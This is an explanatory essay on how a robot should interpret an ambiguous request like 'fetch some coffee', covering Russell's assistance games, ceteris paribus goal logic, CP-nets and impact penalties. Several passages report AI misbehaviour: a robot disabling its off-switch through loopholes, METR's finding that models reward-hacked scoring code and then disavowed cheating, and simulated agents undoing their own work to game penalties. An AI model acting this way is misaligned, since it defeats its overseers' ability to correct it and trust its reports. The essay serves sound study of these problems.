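# What "fetch some coffee" means to a robot: acting on an ambiguous request under uncertainty about what the person wants

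## What the request leaves open

People give short instructions and leave out much of what they care about. A machine that follows instructions therefore needs a way to deal with what is missing, and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers disagree about how it should do this. They often discuss the example of a person telling a robot to fetch some coffee. Stuart Russell, who uses this example, is a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and wrote a well-known AI textbook with Peter Norvig. In *A Brief Summary of Research on Provably Beneficial AI*, a set of slides from 2017, he listed "What is an instruction?" among his current research topics. In his 2019 slides, *Provably Beneficial AI*, he asked what "fetch some coffee" means and how a robot so unsure about what people prefer can do anything useful.

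Russell usually calls the person Harriet and the robot Robbie. Harriet's request leaves open which object she means, which variety she would like, what limits she puts on the errand, and what she wants the coffee for.

Even the object of the request is ambiguous. *Fetch The Coffee!*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, lists about fifteen questions a robot would have to settle to behave like a human helper. Several concern only what to bring: whose coffee it is, whether it should arrive as a drink or as dry grounds, whether to bring the cups and sugar too, and whether a photograph of a cup of coffee, downloaded from the web, would satisfy the request. People answer these questions without noticing them, because they know what coffee is and what others do with it. A robot with the same knowledge could answer most of them by looking round the kitchen.

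Looking round the kitchen helps the robot less in working out what kind of coffee to bring. Two people can make the same request in the same room and want different coffee, with or without milk, in a small or large cup, now or when the visitors arrive. The robot can settle these details only from facts about Harriet.

Limits are a larger problem. Harriet would rather go without coffee if it were too expensive, too far away or too slow to arrive. She would also rather Robbie did not knock over a vase on the way or take the last of a colleague's supply. Nobody mentions such things when asking for coffee, and nobody could mention them all, because anything Harriet cares about can become a limit if the errand affects it. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) reports Russell's more general point that designers cannot include and correctly weight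 every goal, exception and caveat, or even know what the right ones are.

The request also leaves open why Harriet wants coffee. She may want the taste, something to offer a guest, or a way to stay awake on a long drive. If there is a full pot on the counter, Robbie can ignore the difference, since the same cup serves every purpose. If the coffee has run out, what Robbie could bring instead depends on her purpose.

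### The literal reading

AI researchers traditionally gave robots a simple way to handle this ambiguity, which Russell (2019) describes in *Human Compatible: Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. The request becomes the robot's goal, and any sequence of actions that ends with Harriet having a cup of coffee counts as a solution. The robot can typically also rank solutions, perhaps by time, distance, cost and the quality of the coffee. This reading belongs to what Russell calls the standard model of AI, in which a machine is intelligent to the extent that its actions can be expected to achieve its objectives. The machine is given its objective and has no reason to consider what the person wants beyond it.

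Russell tells a story in which Harriet stops at a gas station in the desert and sends her robot, Robbie, for coffee. The station has none, so Robbie sets off at three miles an hour for the nearest town, two hundred miles away, and returns ten days later with the dried-up remains of one cup. Meanwhile, Harriet has been drinking iced tea and Coca-Cola, which the station's owner had plenty of.

Robbie got the object right and chose an acceptable variety. The problem is the request's limits and purpose. Perhaps Harriet only needed perking up, as Russell suggests, and asked for coffee because she wrongly believed the station sold it. In that case, the tea would have been enough.

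The robot does count time and distance against a plan, but a better ranking would not have prevented the trip, because a ranking compares solutions only with one another. A four-hundred-mile round trip ranks below every shorter trip that ends in coffee, and in this desert no shorter trip does. On the literal reading, coming back after five minutes to report that the station has only tea is not a solution, so it never enters the ranking. To repair this, a designer would have to put "no coffee" on the same scale as "coffee after ten days". A bare goal doesn't include the information needed to do that, so the designer would have to put a number on how much Harriet wants coffee compared with the other things she wants.

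### Why prohibitions do not repair it

A designer might keep the goal of fetching coffee and forbid bad ways of reaching it. The logician Moshe Vardi raised this possibility at a conference on beneficial AI in 2017. He was concerned that a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to stop people from switching it off, since it can't fetch coffee once it is off. In Russell's paraphrase, Vardi suggested making the goal "fetch the coffee while not disabling your off-switch".

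Russell answers that a robot could obey this prohibition exactly and still make the switch useless, for instance by surrounding it with a moat full of piranhas or zapping anyone who came near. He compares writing such prohibitions to writing tax law without loopholes, which governments have failed to do for thousands of years. If a sufficiently intelligent machine's objective gives it an incentive to reach some result, rules written by people will generally fail to prevent that result or an equivalent one, which Russell calls the *loophole principle*.

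In the desert errand, a rule against traveling more than a mile would still let Robbie telephone the town and have a taxi bring the coffee at Harriet's expense. A spending cap would still let it pester passing motorists for their coffee. Each rule blocks one way of getting the coffee but leaves Robbie with the same incentive to find another. Russell would rather change the incentive. He argues that a robot that wants to defer to people is the best protection against misbehavior, just as a taxpayer who wants to pay is the best protection against tax avoidance.

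The loophole principle is a generalisation from experience with clever people, and Russell does not offer a proof of it. It also applies only to machines that are "sufficiently intelligent". A delivery cart on a fenced route will not find the taxi loophole, so a short list of rules may be enough for it.

Yann LeCun, then at Facebook, made a related point in an online exchange, *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. He wrote that it would take a "fantasy world" for people to be clever enough to build a superintelligent machine and foolish enough to give it a crude objective with no safeguards. He argued that designers can write safeguards into the objective and add new ones when unforeseen behaviour turns up, much as carmakers fit brakes. He pointed out that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. Russell replied that this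 example supported his own view, because the company had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people and had corrected it only afterwards.

LeCun's approach looks good enough for coffee. Someone notices the ten-day walk and adds a limit on distance, and nobody is much worse off. But this depends on mistakes being visible and doing little harm, and on the machine not resisting correction. Vardi's extra clause was meant to secure that last condition, so if Russell is right about the moat, LeCun cannot simply assume that the machine won't resist.

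### Two machines under one name

Robbie's behaviour in the desert is still odd. The robot understands an English sentence, recognises that a gas station has no coffee, and travels to a distant town to get a cup, but it cannot see that Harriet would not want any of this. *Fetch The Coffee!* uses this kind of oddity to argue against Russell's off-switch example.

One of the two machines the post contrasts is the "Javan Roomba", a coffee cart with a cup holder on top, named after the robot vacuum cleaner. Its programmers settled in advance nearly every question about how to fetch coffee, through hard coding and the way they built the cart. It can't freeze the coffee to avoid spills. At worst, it might scald someone's ankle, as other machinery could.

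The "Promethean Servant" can take requests nobody trained it for, such as asking Sandra whether the meeting is still at two or finding a cure for Alzheimer's disease. It has to work out from general knowledge whose coffee Harriet means, how much she wants and whether it can go by way of Timbuktu. To accept the off-switch example, readers must believe that the servant gets all this right but still counts the errand as a success if somebody dies in the course of it. The post considers this unlikely, since the principles that produce the other right answers should produce the right answer here too. It also attributes part of the example's persuasiveness to its labels. Russell's proof concerns a toy mathematical model in which pressing a button is just one more action, but the labels "fetch the coffee" and "switch off the human" lead readers to imagine the servant.

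Other critics of Russell's worries have made similar points. The psychologist Steven Pinker considers the ability to interpret a speaker's intentions in context part of intelligence. The roboticist Rodney Brooks thinks any program clever enough to subvert human society in pursuit of the goals people set it would also understand the problems it was causing them.

Much of this objection is right. A robot that understands "fetch" and "coffee" as people do will not deliver a photograph, and that understanding settles most of what Harriet leaves open about the object. The Robbie of the gas station is also, as the objection implies, a hybrid of the cart and the servant. But such a hybrid can be built, with one component that turns English into a goal and a planner that pursues it. If the planner receives only the goal "Harriet has coffee", it gets none of what the language component could have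 inferred about Harriet's patience.

### Knowing and being built to act on it

This point is central to Russell's reply. He grants to Brooks that a machine may be well aware of the problems it causes for people, but says they are "none of its concern" if its objective omits them. Against Pinker, he argues that nothing in the standard model makes a machine take account of goals that nobody gave it. At mile ninety, Robbie might predict with great accuracy that Harriet has had her fill of iced tea and wants to go home, but it would keep walking because the prediction plays no part in choosing its next step.

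Giving the machine a broader objective does not obviously help. The servant fetches coffee because its objective is to fulfil requests. One commenter under the forum post replied that such a machine might fetch coffee impeccably and still do terrible things to serve that objective, such as breeding creatures that constantly make easy requests. The scenario is fanciful, but the loophole principle also applies to this broader objective, because the designers' formula for "fulfilling requests" will leave things out too.

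Evidence on this now comes from tests of real systems as well as thought experiments. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models from several developers that obtained impossibly high scores on test tasks by exploiting bugs in the scoring code or subverting the task set-up. METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI systems, does not attribute this to a failure of understanding. The models showed awareness that their behaviour went against what users intended, and disavowed cheating when asked about it. The finding does not show how often a household robot would misbehave, since a kitchen has no automatic scorer to exploit. It does show that a system can understand what people mean and then do something else, which the objection treats as improbable.

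A good coffee robot has to understand Harriet and also act on what it understands. Russell finds a clue to the second requirement in his critics' own intuition. He writes that it would seem stupid to us for a machine to change the colour of the sky as a side effect of some other job and ignore people's obvious displeasure. He attributes that reaction to the fact that humans care about the preferences of others and know that they don't know all of those preferences. He proposes building both traits into the machine.

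### The terms of the proposal

Stating the proposal exactly takes a few terms from probability and decision theory. An *outcome* is a complete description of how things turn out, including everything Harriet cares about. In one outcome, she gets coffee at ten past nine, spends four dollars, and the vase is intact. A *preference* is a ranking of outcomes by how much she wants them. She might rank that outcome above no coffee and an intact vase, and rank both above coffee and a broken vase. *Utility* is a number assigned to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes she prefers. Suppose, for illustration, that a cup of coffee has a utility of 10 if Harriet wants one and −5 if she does not, because she has paid for a drink she will pour away. No coffee has a utility of 0.

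Robbie does not know whether Harriet wants coffee, so it works with probabilities. Its *prior* is the set of probabilities it holds before it sees a piece of evidence, and its *posterior* is the set it holds afterwards. Suppose the prior probability that she wants coffee is 30 percent. Robbie also estimates that she would ask for it half the time if she wanted it, and one time in a hundred if she did not, through a slip of the tongue. The probability that she wants coffee and asks for it is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, and the probability that she asks without wanting it is 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.007. Once she asks, the posterior probability that she wants coffee is 0.15 / 0.157, or about 95.5 percent.

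The *expected value* of an action is the average of the utilities it might lead to, weighted by probability. Before the request, fetching coffee has an expected value of 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × (−5) = −0.5, so Robbie does better to stay where it is. After the request, the expected value is 0.955 × 10 + 0.045 × (−5), or about 9.3, so Robbie now has a good reason to go, though it is still uncertain about what Harriet wants.

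People do not always choose what is best for them, and the slip of the tongue is one example. A *noisily rational* person is more likely to choose a better option than a worse one. In the version Russell uses, the probability of an error falls exponentially with the size of the error. Suppose Harriet's chance of choosing a drink is proportional to *e* raised to the power of its utility. If coffee has a utility of 10 and tea 8, she chooses tea about one time in eight. If the alternative to coffee has a utility of only 2, she chooses it about once in three thousand times. Robbie can therefore learn from her choices without assuming that each one is best for her.

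An *assistance game* is a formal model in which a person and a robot both aim at what the person wants, but only the person knows what that is. Researchers first called these cooperative inverse reinforcement learning games, and some papers still use that name. A robot in an assistance game that watches Russell's morning routine should learn that he sometimes wants coffee, without coming to want coffee for itself.

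Russell's smallest example involves paperclips and staples. Harriet values a paperclip and a staple at amounts that add up to a dollar, and Robbie has no idea how the dollar divides. She moves first and makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. Robbie then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 45 cents to her and a staple 55. If she were acting alone, she would make two staples, worth $1.10. But Robbie would take two staples as a sign that she much prefers staples and would make 90 of them, worth $49.50. If she makes one of each, worth $1.00, Robbie makes 50 of each, worth $50, so she gives up ten cents on her own move and gains fifty on Robbie's. In the solution of the game, she makes one of each whenever she values a paperclip at between 44.6 and 55.4 cents. Robbie doesn't learn the exact figure but makes the same choice it would make if it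 knew.

Harriet's choice works as a message because she knows that Robbie will interpret it and act on it. A request for coffee is the same kind of message, put in ordinary words. The model assumes that Harriet knows her own preferences and plays the game correctly. Russell suggests that the next case to study might be one in which she is unsure of her preferences.

According to Russell, the request suggests that coffee is worth more to Harriet than Robbie had expected, all else equal. He adds that Robbie's uncertainty about the value of everything else does not matter as long as Robbie leaves everything else unchanged. This alone would keep Robbie from going to the town, since a ten-day absence would change many things whose value to Harriet Robbie does not know.

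## A goal as a preference with all else equal

Russell's answer relies on the phrase "all else equal", which AI researchers had defined exactly almost thirty years earlier. In *Preferential Semantics for Goals*, Wellman and Doyle (1991) asked what it means for a planner, a program that works out its own sequence of actions, to have a goal. A planner uses a goal to divide the possible states of the world into those that satisfy it and those that do not. This does not help it choose between two plans that both reach the goal, or decide what to do when no plan can. If the town two hundred miles away had also run out of coffee, the goal alone would have given Robbie no more reason to bring Harriet tea than to bring her sand.

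They use a standard example from planning research, a hungry monkey whose goal is to have bananas. Outcomes where it has bananas differ in how long it took to get them, how many there are, how good they are and whether the monkey slipped on a peel. Many of these outcomes are worse for the monkey than many outcomes without bananas. But anyone who judged the monkey only by its goal would find nothing irrational in its behavior, no matter how long it searched or how often it fell.

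Wellman and Doyle also point out that a goal usually both marks some outcomes as desirable and commits the planner to pursuing them. Their definition covers only desirability, and they leave commitment to other theories. This suits the coffee errand, where Robbie was too committed to his goal and knew too little about which outcomes were desirable. Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, similarly treats Harriet's command as information about her preferences, not as a goal to reach regardless of the consequences.

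### Why coffee cannot always beat no coffee

The simplest way to turn a goal into a preference is to rank every outcome with coffee at least as high as every outcome without it. Doyle, Shoham and Wellman (1991) proved in *A Logic of Relative Desire* that this fails when a person has several independent goals. Suppose Harriet wants coffee and also wants the vase intact, and Robbie has to compare getting coffee but breaking the vase with leaving the vase intact but getting no coffee. The coffee rule ranks the first outcome at least as high as the second, and the vase rule ranks the second at least as high as the first, so Harriet must be indifferent between them.

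However many goals Harriet has, outcomes still fall into three levels, depending on whether they satisfy all of her goals, some of them or none. A robot that satisfied nine of her ten goals would do exactly as well as a robot that satisfied one.

Doyle and Wellman (1994), in *Representing Preferences as Ceteris Paribus Comparatives*, give the example of someone who prefers high pay to low pay and short hours to long ones. Under the simple rule, this person has to regard a well-paid job with long hours as exactly as good as a badly paid job with short hours. They would contradict themselves if they then added that they would take the well-paid job. People do reveal their preferences piece by piece, so the rule is too strong. The weaker rule that replaced it is usually called *ceteris paribus*, Latin for "other things being equal."

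### Outcomes that differ in one respect

The weaker rule compares two outcomes only if they differ in the goal and match in everything else. Wellman and Doyle state it using a *framing*, which describes each outcome as a list of attributes, such as whether Harriet has coffee, how much she has spent and whether the vase is intact. Different outcomes must have different lists, so the description keeps every difference that matters to her. In symbols, if Ω is the set of outcomes, a framing is a one-to-one map φ: Ω → A₁ × … × Aₙ, where each Aᵢ is the set of values one attribute can take.

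Now let γ stand for "Harriet has coffee", ¬γ for "Harriet does not have coffee" and *b* for any setting of all the other attributes. Write ≽ for "is at least as good as". Then γ is a *goal* in the framing φ if

(γ, *b*) ≽ (¬γ, *b*)

for every *b* for which both outcomes are possible. It is a *strict goal* if γ is a goal and ¬γ is not, which means that for at least one *b* Harriet definitely prefers the outcome with coffee. The other attributes can make coffee irrelevant to her, but they can never make her prefer to go without it.

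A set of goals then gives Robbie a ranking of whole outcomes. One outcome ranks at least as high as another if they agree on everything the goals don't cover and the first satisfies every goal that the second satisfies. Suppose the goals are coffee and an intact vase. With all else equal, the outcome with both ranks highest and the outcome with neither ranks lowest. Coffee with a broken vase and no coffee with an intact vase fall between them, but are not ranked against each other. Two outcomes are also unranked if they differ in something the goals don't cover, such as whether the visitors have arrived. Mathematicians call this a *partial order* because it leaves some pairs unranked.

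Wellman and Doyle prove that the partial order contains all the information in the goals when the framing is *exact*, meaning that every combination of attribute values is a possible outcome. In that case, one outcome ranks at least as high as another in the partial order if, and only if, it does so in every complete preference order that fits the goals. If Robbie knows only Harriet's goals, it therefore cannot work out whether she prefers coffee with a broken vase or an intact vase with no coffee. It also needs to know how strongly she feels about the coffee and the vase.

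Other researchers had specified how strong the preference is, for instance by giving each goal a fixed amount of utility. Wellman and Doyle accept that this is consistent with their definition but say it assumes far more than people usually mean by a goal. Peter Haddawy and Steve Hanks had instead limited how much utility could vary among the outcomes that satisfy a goal, and among those that do not. Wellman and Doyle reply that when a person has several objectives, differences in other things can exceed any fixed limit. For example, fetching a cup of coffee might take no trouble or require a ten-day absence.

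### Von Wright's logic of preference

The idea behind the definition came from philosophy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic* (2025), the logical study of preference is usually dated to a 1957 book by Sören Halldén, followed in 1963 by Georg Henrik von Wright's *The Logic of Preference*. Von Wright explained preferences through the changes a person would choose. If Harriet prefers coffee to tea and has both, she would rather lose the tea. If she has only coffee, she would rather keep it than swap it for tea, and if she has only tea, she would rather swap. If she has neither, she would rather gain coffee than tea.

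Von Wright also required a preference to hold whatever else is true, as long as everything else is the same in both outcomes. Logicians call this principle *amplification*. If Harriet prefers coffee to no coffee, she prefers it whether the vase is intact in both outcomes or broken in both. In *Everything Else Being Equal*, van Benthem, Girard and Roy (2009) give the example of someone who prefers a raincoat to an umbrella but might still choose an umbrella and boots over a raincoat and no boots. This does not contradict the preference, because the two options also differ in whether they include boots.

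*CP-nets* (Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues, 2011) quotes an everyday example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who told his wife, "A round table is better than a square one." He meant that a round table was better than a square table that did not differ significantly in height, wood, price and so on, not that any round table was better than any square one.

Von Wright (1972), in *The logic of preference reconsidered*, later considered calling a state of affairs good whenever a person prefers it to its opposite with all else equal. This is very close to what Wellman and Doyle would call a goal. He thought this definition conflicted with deep-rooted intuitions about value, and that a better one would compare each state with one that has no value. Harriet might prefer coffee to no coffee only because she gets a headache without it. Coffee would then be better than the alternative without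 being good. The objection matters less for a robot, which has to choose between outcomes but not decide whether any of them is good.

### Coffee from the pot and coffee for $22

Suppose there is coffee in the kitchen pot. Robbie compares two outcomes in which Harriet has spent nothing and has an intact vase, one where she has a cup of coffee and one where she doesn't. They differ only in the coffee, so her request means she prefers the one with it, however she feels about money or vases.

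Suppose instead that the only coffee costs $22. Buying it would leave Harriet with coffee but $22 less. That outcome differs from not buying it in both coffee and money, so the definition doesn't rank the two. As Russell notes, a robot with no information about how Harriet weighs coffee against money cannot tell whether buying it would be good for her.

Adding that Harriet would rather keep her money, all else equal, does not help. Whether a cup is worth one cent or a thousand dollars to her, she prefers coffee to no coffee at any given level of spending, and she prefers to spend less. But she would refuse both the $22 cup and a fifty-cent cup in the first case and gladly accept either in the second. The definition therefore protects Harriet from the ten-day walk, but it gives Robbie no more reason to buy coffee at an ordinary price than at an absurd one.

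Strictly, all else is never equal, because pouring a cup lowers the level in the pot, dirties a mug and takes a minute of Robbie's time. Wellman and Doyle can answer that outcomes only have to record differences a person cares about, and Harriet probably does not care about the level in the pot. But then Robbie has to know which differences she does not care about, and Russell's point was that Robbie could manage without knowing her other preferences. Hansson's word "significantly" depends on the same unstated assumption that Robbie knows which differences matter. I think this is a modest assumption, since it is much easier to know that nobody minds a dirty mug than to know what Harriet would pay for coffee, but Robbie does need it.

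The definition also has an odd consequence when coffee is never free. Suppose every possible outcome with coffee costs $3 and every outcome without it costs nothing. Then no two outcomes match in spending and differ in coffee. The condition applies only when both outcomes are possible, so having coffee and not having coffee both count as goals, and neither is strict. Robbie would learn nothing from Harriet's request. A designer can avoid this by including imaginary outcomes, such as a free cup, and Doyle and Wellman suggest a similar use of fictitious cases to fill gaps in a ranking. The free cup makes coffee a strict goal again, but it does not help Robbie decide whether to pay the $3.

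### Reaching a goal can leave Harriet worse off

Wellman and Doyle note that achieving a goal need not raise expected utility. Suppose a cup of coffee is worth $2 to Harriet whatever else is true, so coffee is a strict goal. The only route to the pot runs past a vase worth $30 to her, and Robbie has a one in ten chance of breaking it. Fetching the coffee is certain to achieve the goal, but its expected value is $2 − 0.1 × $30 = −$1. The definition of a goal compares outcomes in which the vase is in the same state, but fetching the coffee changes the probability that the vase breaks.

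Breaking a goal into parts can cause a similar problem. Planners routinely do this, treating "coffee with milk" as two subgoals, coffee and milk. Doyle and colleagues show that a person can want two things together without wanting either separately. Suppose Harriet ranks coffee with milk first, then nothing, then black coffee, then plain milk. Coffee with milk is a goal, but coffee is not, because without milk she would rather have nothing. A robot that pours the coffee before finding that the milk has run out has completed a subgoal and made her worse off. Wellman and Doyle conclude that planners can still divide goals, but that designers need further assumptions about a person's preferences to justify it.

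### How the description of outcomes changes the goal

Whether something is a goal also depends on the attributes a designer uses to describe outcomes. Wellman and Doyle give an example with three: whether I am wearing a raincoat, whether I am out in the rain and whether my dog has fleas. I prefer that my dog not have fleas and that I not be out in the rain. I prefer to wear the raincoat if I am out in the rain and not to wear it otherwise. If these are the attributes, neither wearing the raincoat nor not wearing it is a goal, because my preference depends on whether I am out in the rain.

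A designer could instead describe the same outcomes, with no loss of information, using these attributes: whether I am wearing a raincoat, whether the dog has fleas, whether I am in the dry with a raincoat, and whether I am in the dry without one. But if I am in the dry, putting on the raincoat also changes the last two attributes, so the outcomes with and without it no longer match in everything else. Only outcomes in the rain can still be compared, so wearing a raincoat is now a goal.

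Whether coffee is a goal can also depend on which attributes the designer chooses, even when the person's preferences stay the same. Suppose Harriet wants coffee when she has to work late but not on free evenings, because it keeps her awake. If the attributes are "coffee" and "working late", neither coffee nor its absence is a goal. If the designer replaces "working late" with "coffee on a free evening" and "no coffee on a free evening", coffee becomes a goal. If the replacements are "coffee on a late evening" and "no coffee on a late evening", going without coffee becomes a goal.

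Wellman and Doyle prove that this always happens with preferences that can reverse. If neither a proposition nor its opposite is a strict goal in some framing, then either the person is indifferent to it in every framing, or it is a strict goal in one framing and its opposite is a strict goal in another. Both of these framings can be free of redundant attributes, so a designer cannot prevent this by banning such attributes. The dependence on framing disappears for preferences that never reverse, because anything that is a goal in an exact framing is then a goal in every framing.

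They suggest several ways to deal with reversals. A designer can build the condition into the goal, making it "either I am not in the rain or I am wearing a raincoat", look for a more basic goal, such as being dry, or restrict the goal to outcomes in which it is raining. Harriet's more basic goal might be staying alert until her work is done. That would be the better goal for a robot to have, since tea might also satisfy it, but Harriet did not mention it.

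Later researchers worked on what "all else" should cover. Doyle and Wellman say that von Wright's logic did not deal with how to decide what to hold equal, and they let the answer vary with the context. Van Benthem and colleagues put the list of things to hold equal into the preference statement, and they give a complete set of axioms for finite lists. In 2025, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy described the general case, with infinite lists, as an open problem. Harriet's request raises a more basic practical difficulty, since she is unlikely to give any list when she asks for coffee.

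### The request as evidence of value

Russell also says that the request raises Robbie's estimate of what coffee is worth to Harriet, which goes further than a ranking. His slides give no numbers, but a small example shows what this adds. Suppose Robbie thinks a cup is worth $0, $2 or $6 to Harriet, and that she is more likely to ask for one the more it is worth to her.

| Value of a cup | Prior probability | Chance that she asks | Prior × chance | Posterior probability |
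|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 0.6 | 0.02 | 0.012 | 0.091 |
| $2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.060 | 0.455 |
| $6 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.060 | 0.455 |

Before she asks, the expected value of a cup is 0.6 × $0 + 0.3 × $2 + 0.1 × $6 = $1.20. The fourth column adds to 0.132, and dividing each entry by this total gives the posterior. After she asks, the expected value is 0.455 × $2 + 0.455 × $6, or about $3.64.

After the request, Robbie should buy coffee at any price below $3.64 if it aims to maximise expected value. Buying a $3 cup would have lost Harriet $1.80 on average before the request, but now gains her about 64 cents. A $22 cup would lose her about $18.36 on average, and no request could make it worth buying, because Robbie gave no probability to any value above $6.

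The all-else-equal definition cannot produce this ceiling. In every row of the table, coffee is at least as good as no coffee when nothing else changes, so learning that coffee is a goal does not make any row more or less likely. Learning that it is a strict goal would rule out the first row but would still not help Robbie choose between $2 and $6. The ceiling comes from the third column, which gives how likely Harriet is to ask at each value.

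So the ceiling also depends on how likely Robbie thinks Harriet is to ask at each value. If she had a 0.2 chance of asking out of habit even when a cup was worth nothing to her, the expected value after the request would be only $2. If she were equally likely to ask at every value, it would stay at $1.20. In general, if *V* is the value of a cup and *p*(*V*) is the chance that she asks at that value, the expected value after the request is E[*V* × *p*(*V*)] / E[*p*(*V*)], where E is the average over the prior. This is higher than the original expected value exactly when *V* and *p*(*V*) are positively correlated.

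The ranking of the cup from the pot holds whatever a cup is worth, while the $3.64 estimate depends on the prior and the chances that Harriet would ask. A robot that had learned its prior from wealthier customers could regularly overpay with no sign of the error in its calculations. The chances of asking are also hard to estimate, partly because they depend on what Harriet believes about the price and whether there is coffee nearby. Still, Robbie needs some such estimate to buy coffee at all. Even at $3, the estimate implies about a 55 percent chance that the cup is worth less to Harriet than it costs. Buying is worthwhile only because a $3 gain is as likely as a $1 loss, and a loss of the full $3 is unlikely.

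### Coffee in the morning, tea at night

Many people want coffee in the morning and tea at night. If the attributes are the drink and the time of day, neither drink is a goal because, as in the raincoat example, the preference depends on the other attribute. Wellman and Doyle mention conditional goals as a remedy but do not develop them.

In 1993, the computer scientist Craig Boutilier proposed an approach in which, as Doyle and Wellman describe it, a preference holds in the most likely or "normal" situations, so "all else equal" becomes "all else normal". The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a man who prefers red wine to white, but not if the red wine is poisoned and the white is not. On this reading, a request for coffee would concern coffee that is fresh and costs roughly what coffee usually costs, so Robbie could buy a $3 cup in a town where coffee costs $3. Doyle and Wellman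 think Boutilier's approach better captures how preferences serve as defaults, while theirs can express preferences that hold in every context. A robot following Boutilier's rule has to know what is normal, and the rule gives it little help with a $22 cup beyond marking the price as unusual.

Boutilier and colleagues later kept "all else equal" and made the preferences conditional. In their conditional preference networks, or *CP-nets*, for each attribute a person names the other attributes that affect their preference about it, then ranks its options for each case. Their first example is a diner who prefers fish soup to vegetable soup, and wants white wine with fish soup and red wine with vegetable soup.

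Harriet's drinks have the same structure if she prefers coffee to tea, takes coffee black and takes tea with milk. These three preferences rank the four options, from best to worst, as black coffee, coffee with milk, tea with milk and black tea. Harriet never said that she prefers badly made coffee to properly made tea, but it follows because coffee with milk and tea with milk differ only in the drink, and she prefers coffee. In a CP-net, a preference automatically matters more than the ones that depend on it, as Boutilier and colleagues point out in their own example. A robot could easily misjudge what Harriet wants if she only meant that she usually drinks coffee.

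Adding the time of day can cause a contradiction. Suppose Harriet wants coffee in the morning and tea at night and does not care, all else equal, whether it is morning or night. Then coffee in the morning is better than tea in the morning, which is as good as tea at night. Tea at night is better than coffee at night, which is as good as coffee in the morning. So coffee in the morning is better than itself. Boutilier and colleagues find the same contradiction in an abstract example and conclude that nobody with such conditional preferences can be indifferent about the condition, all else equal. Robbie does not choose the time of day, so a designer can avoid the problem by treating the time as fixed and ranking only the drinks.

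Boutilier and colleagues prove that a CP-net is always consistent if it has no loops. A loop occurs when preferences about one attribute depend on a second attribute, and preferences about the second depend, directly or through others, on the first. The proof excludes indifference, so it does not apply to the time-of-day example. They also give a quick way for a program to find the best outcome when some attributes are already fixed. The program sets each attribute after the ones that influence it, choosing the best available option each time. At night, it would choose tea and then add milk. If Harriet asked for coffee at night, the program would treat her request as fixed and bring the coffee black.

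Researchers have used this method in software that displays medical records. The doctor who writes a record describes how its images and notes should appear together. The program then treats each reader's latest choices as fixed and rearranges everything else to suit the doctor's preferences. A request for coffee could work similarly. Harriet's words would fix a few attributes, and the robot would use her known preferences to fill in the rest.

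This works less well when the best outcome is unavailable and Robbie has to compare two imperfect ones. *Reasoning about soft constraints and conditional preferences* (2009) notes that comparing two outcomes in a CP-net is NP-hard even when the network has no loops, so no known method is fast in every case, although some special cases are easy. With only a few attributes, computation hardly matters, but the network may not rank the two outcomes. Boutilier and colleagues say that all-else-equal preferences don't imply a position on trade-offs. If Harriet prefers coffee to no coffee and a lower price to a higher one, the network ranks free coffee first. Once the pot is empty, it does not rank a $22 cup against no coffee and no spending. To get a ranking, a designer has to give the attributes weights, which again means deciding how much money a cup of coffee is worth to her.

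## Leaving everything else as it was

Robbie can avoid many questions about what Harriet would trade for coffee by not touching the things it is unsure about. Russell gives a short argument for this policy in his slides.

Let *c* be what a cup of coffee is worth to Harriet and *v* what the intact vase is worth to her, and suppose the two values add up. If Robbie fetches the coffee and goes round the vase, Harriet moves from *v* to *c* + *v*, a gain of *c* however much she values the vase. The vase's value matters only if Robbie breaks it, because then she moves from *v* to *c*.

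The argument so far shows only that Robbie does no damage through ignorance if it leaves the vase alone. Harriet might still be glad to be rid of the vase, so Russell adds a reason to think that the unchanged world is usually a good one. He says the world is roughly in a "stationary distribution", a term from probability theory for the pattern a system settles into when the same processes keep acting on it. Here the process is people acting on their preferences. Suppose Harriet has tried her mugs on several shelves and kept them on the one she likes best. A robot that doesn't know her tastes can only do worse by moving them to another shelf.

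Russell also concludes that a robot can infer preferences from the state of the world. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, give the example of shoes lined up at an entrance. Somebody made an effort to put them there, so a robot can treat their position as that person's choice, even though the person was not trying to communicate anything.

The argument offers a way around an old problem in AI. In 1969, John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described the *frame problem*, in which a description of an action has to cover everything that stays the same as well as what changes. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, point out that a *reward function*, the rule that scores a robot's results, has the same problem. Designers say what the robot should do and forget much of what it should not do. Lindner, Matoba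 and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, split the reward into a part for the task and a part for the rest of the environment. Designers are more likely to get the environment part wrong, because it has to cover everything that could happen outside the task. When Harriet asks for coffee, she gives Robbie only the task part.

### Charging the robot for change

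A designer could build non-interference into Robbie by deducting points for side effects, which researchers call an impact penalty. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the robot's total reward at each step as

*r* − *β* × *d*

Here *r* is the reward for the task, *d* is the distance between the present state and a reference state, and *β* sets how much that distance counts. They use two examples to show what the penalty should do. A robot crossing a room should go round a vase, since that takes little extra effort. A robot making an omelette should break the eggs, since there is no other way to make one. A ban on all irreversible changes would rule out both the omelette and the coffee.

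The choice of reference state matters because the obvious one, the world as the robot found it, can lead the robot to interfere with what other people are doing. Krakovna and colleagues tested this reference state in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer and the robot only has to walk to a certain square. Once the customer eats the sushi, nobody can restore the starting state, so two of the three kinds of penalty they tested led the robot to take the dish off the belt.

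A designer could instead compare the present with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing. This solved the sushi problem but caused another. In a second test, the robot earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken without the robot, so under many versions of the penalty the robot collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues avoid this with a *stepwise* reference state, which they take from Alexander Turner and colleagues. At every step, they compare the world with what it would be if the robot had skipped only its latest action. The robot then receives one penalty for each change, when it makes the change, and gains nothing by undoing its work.

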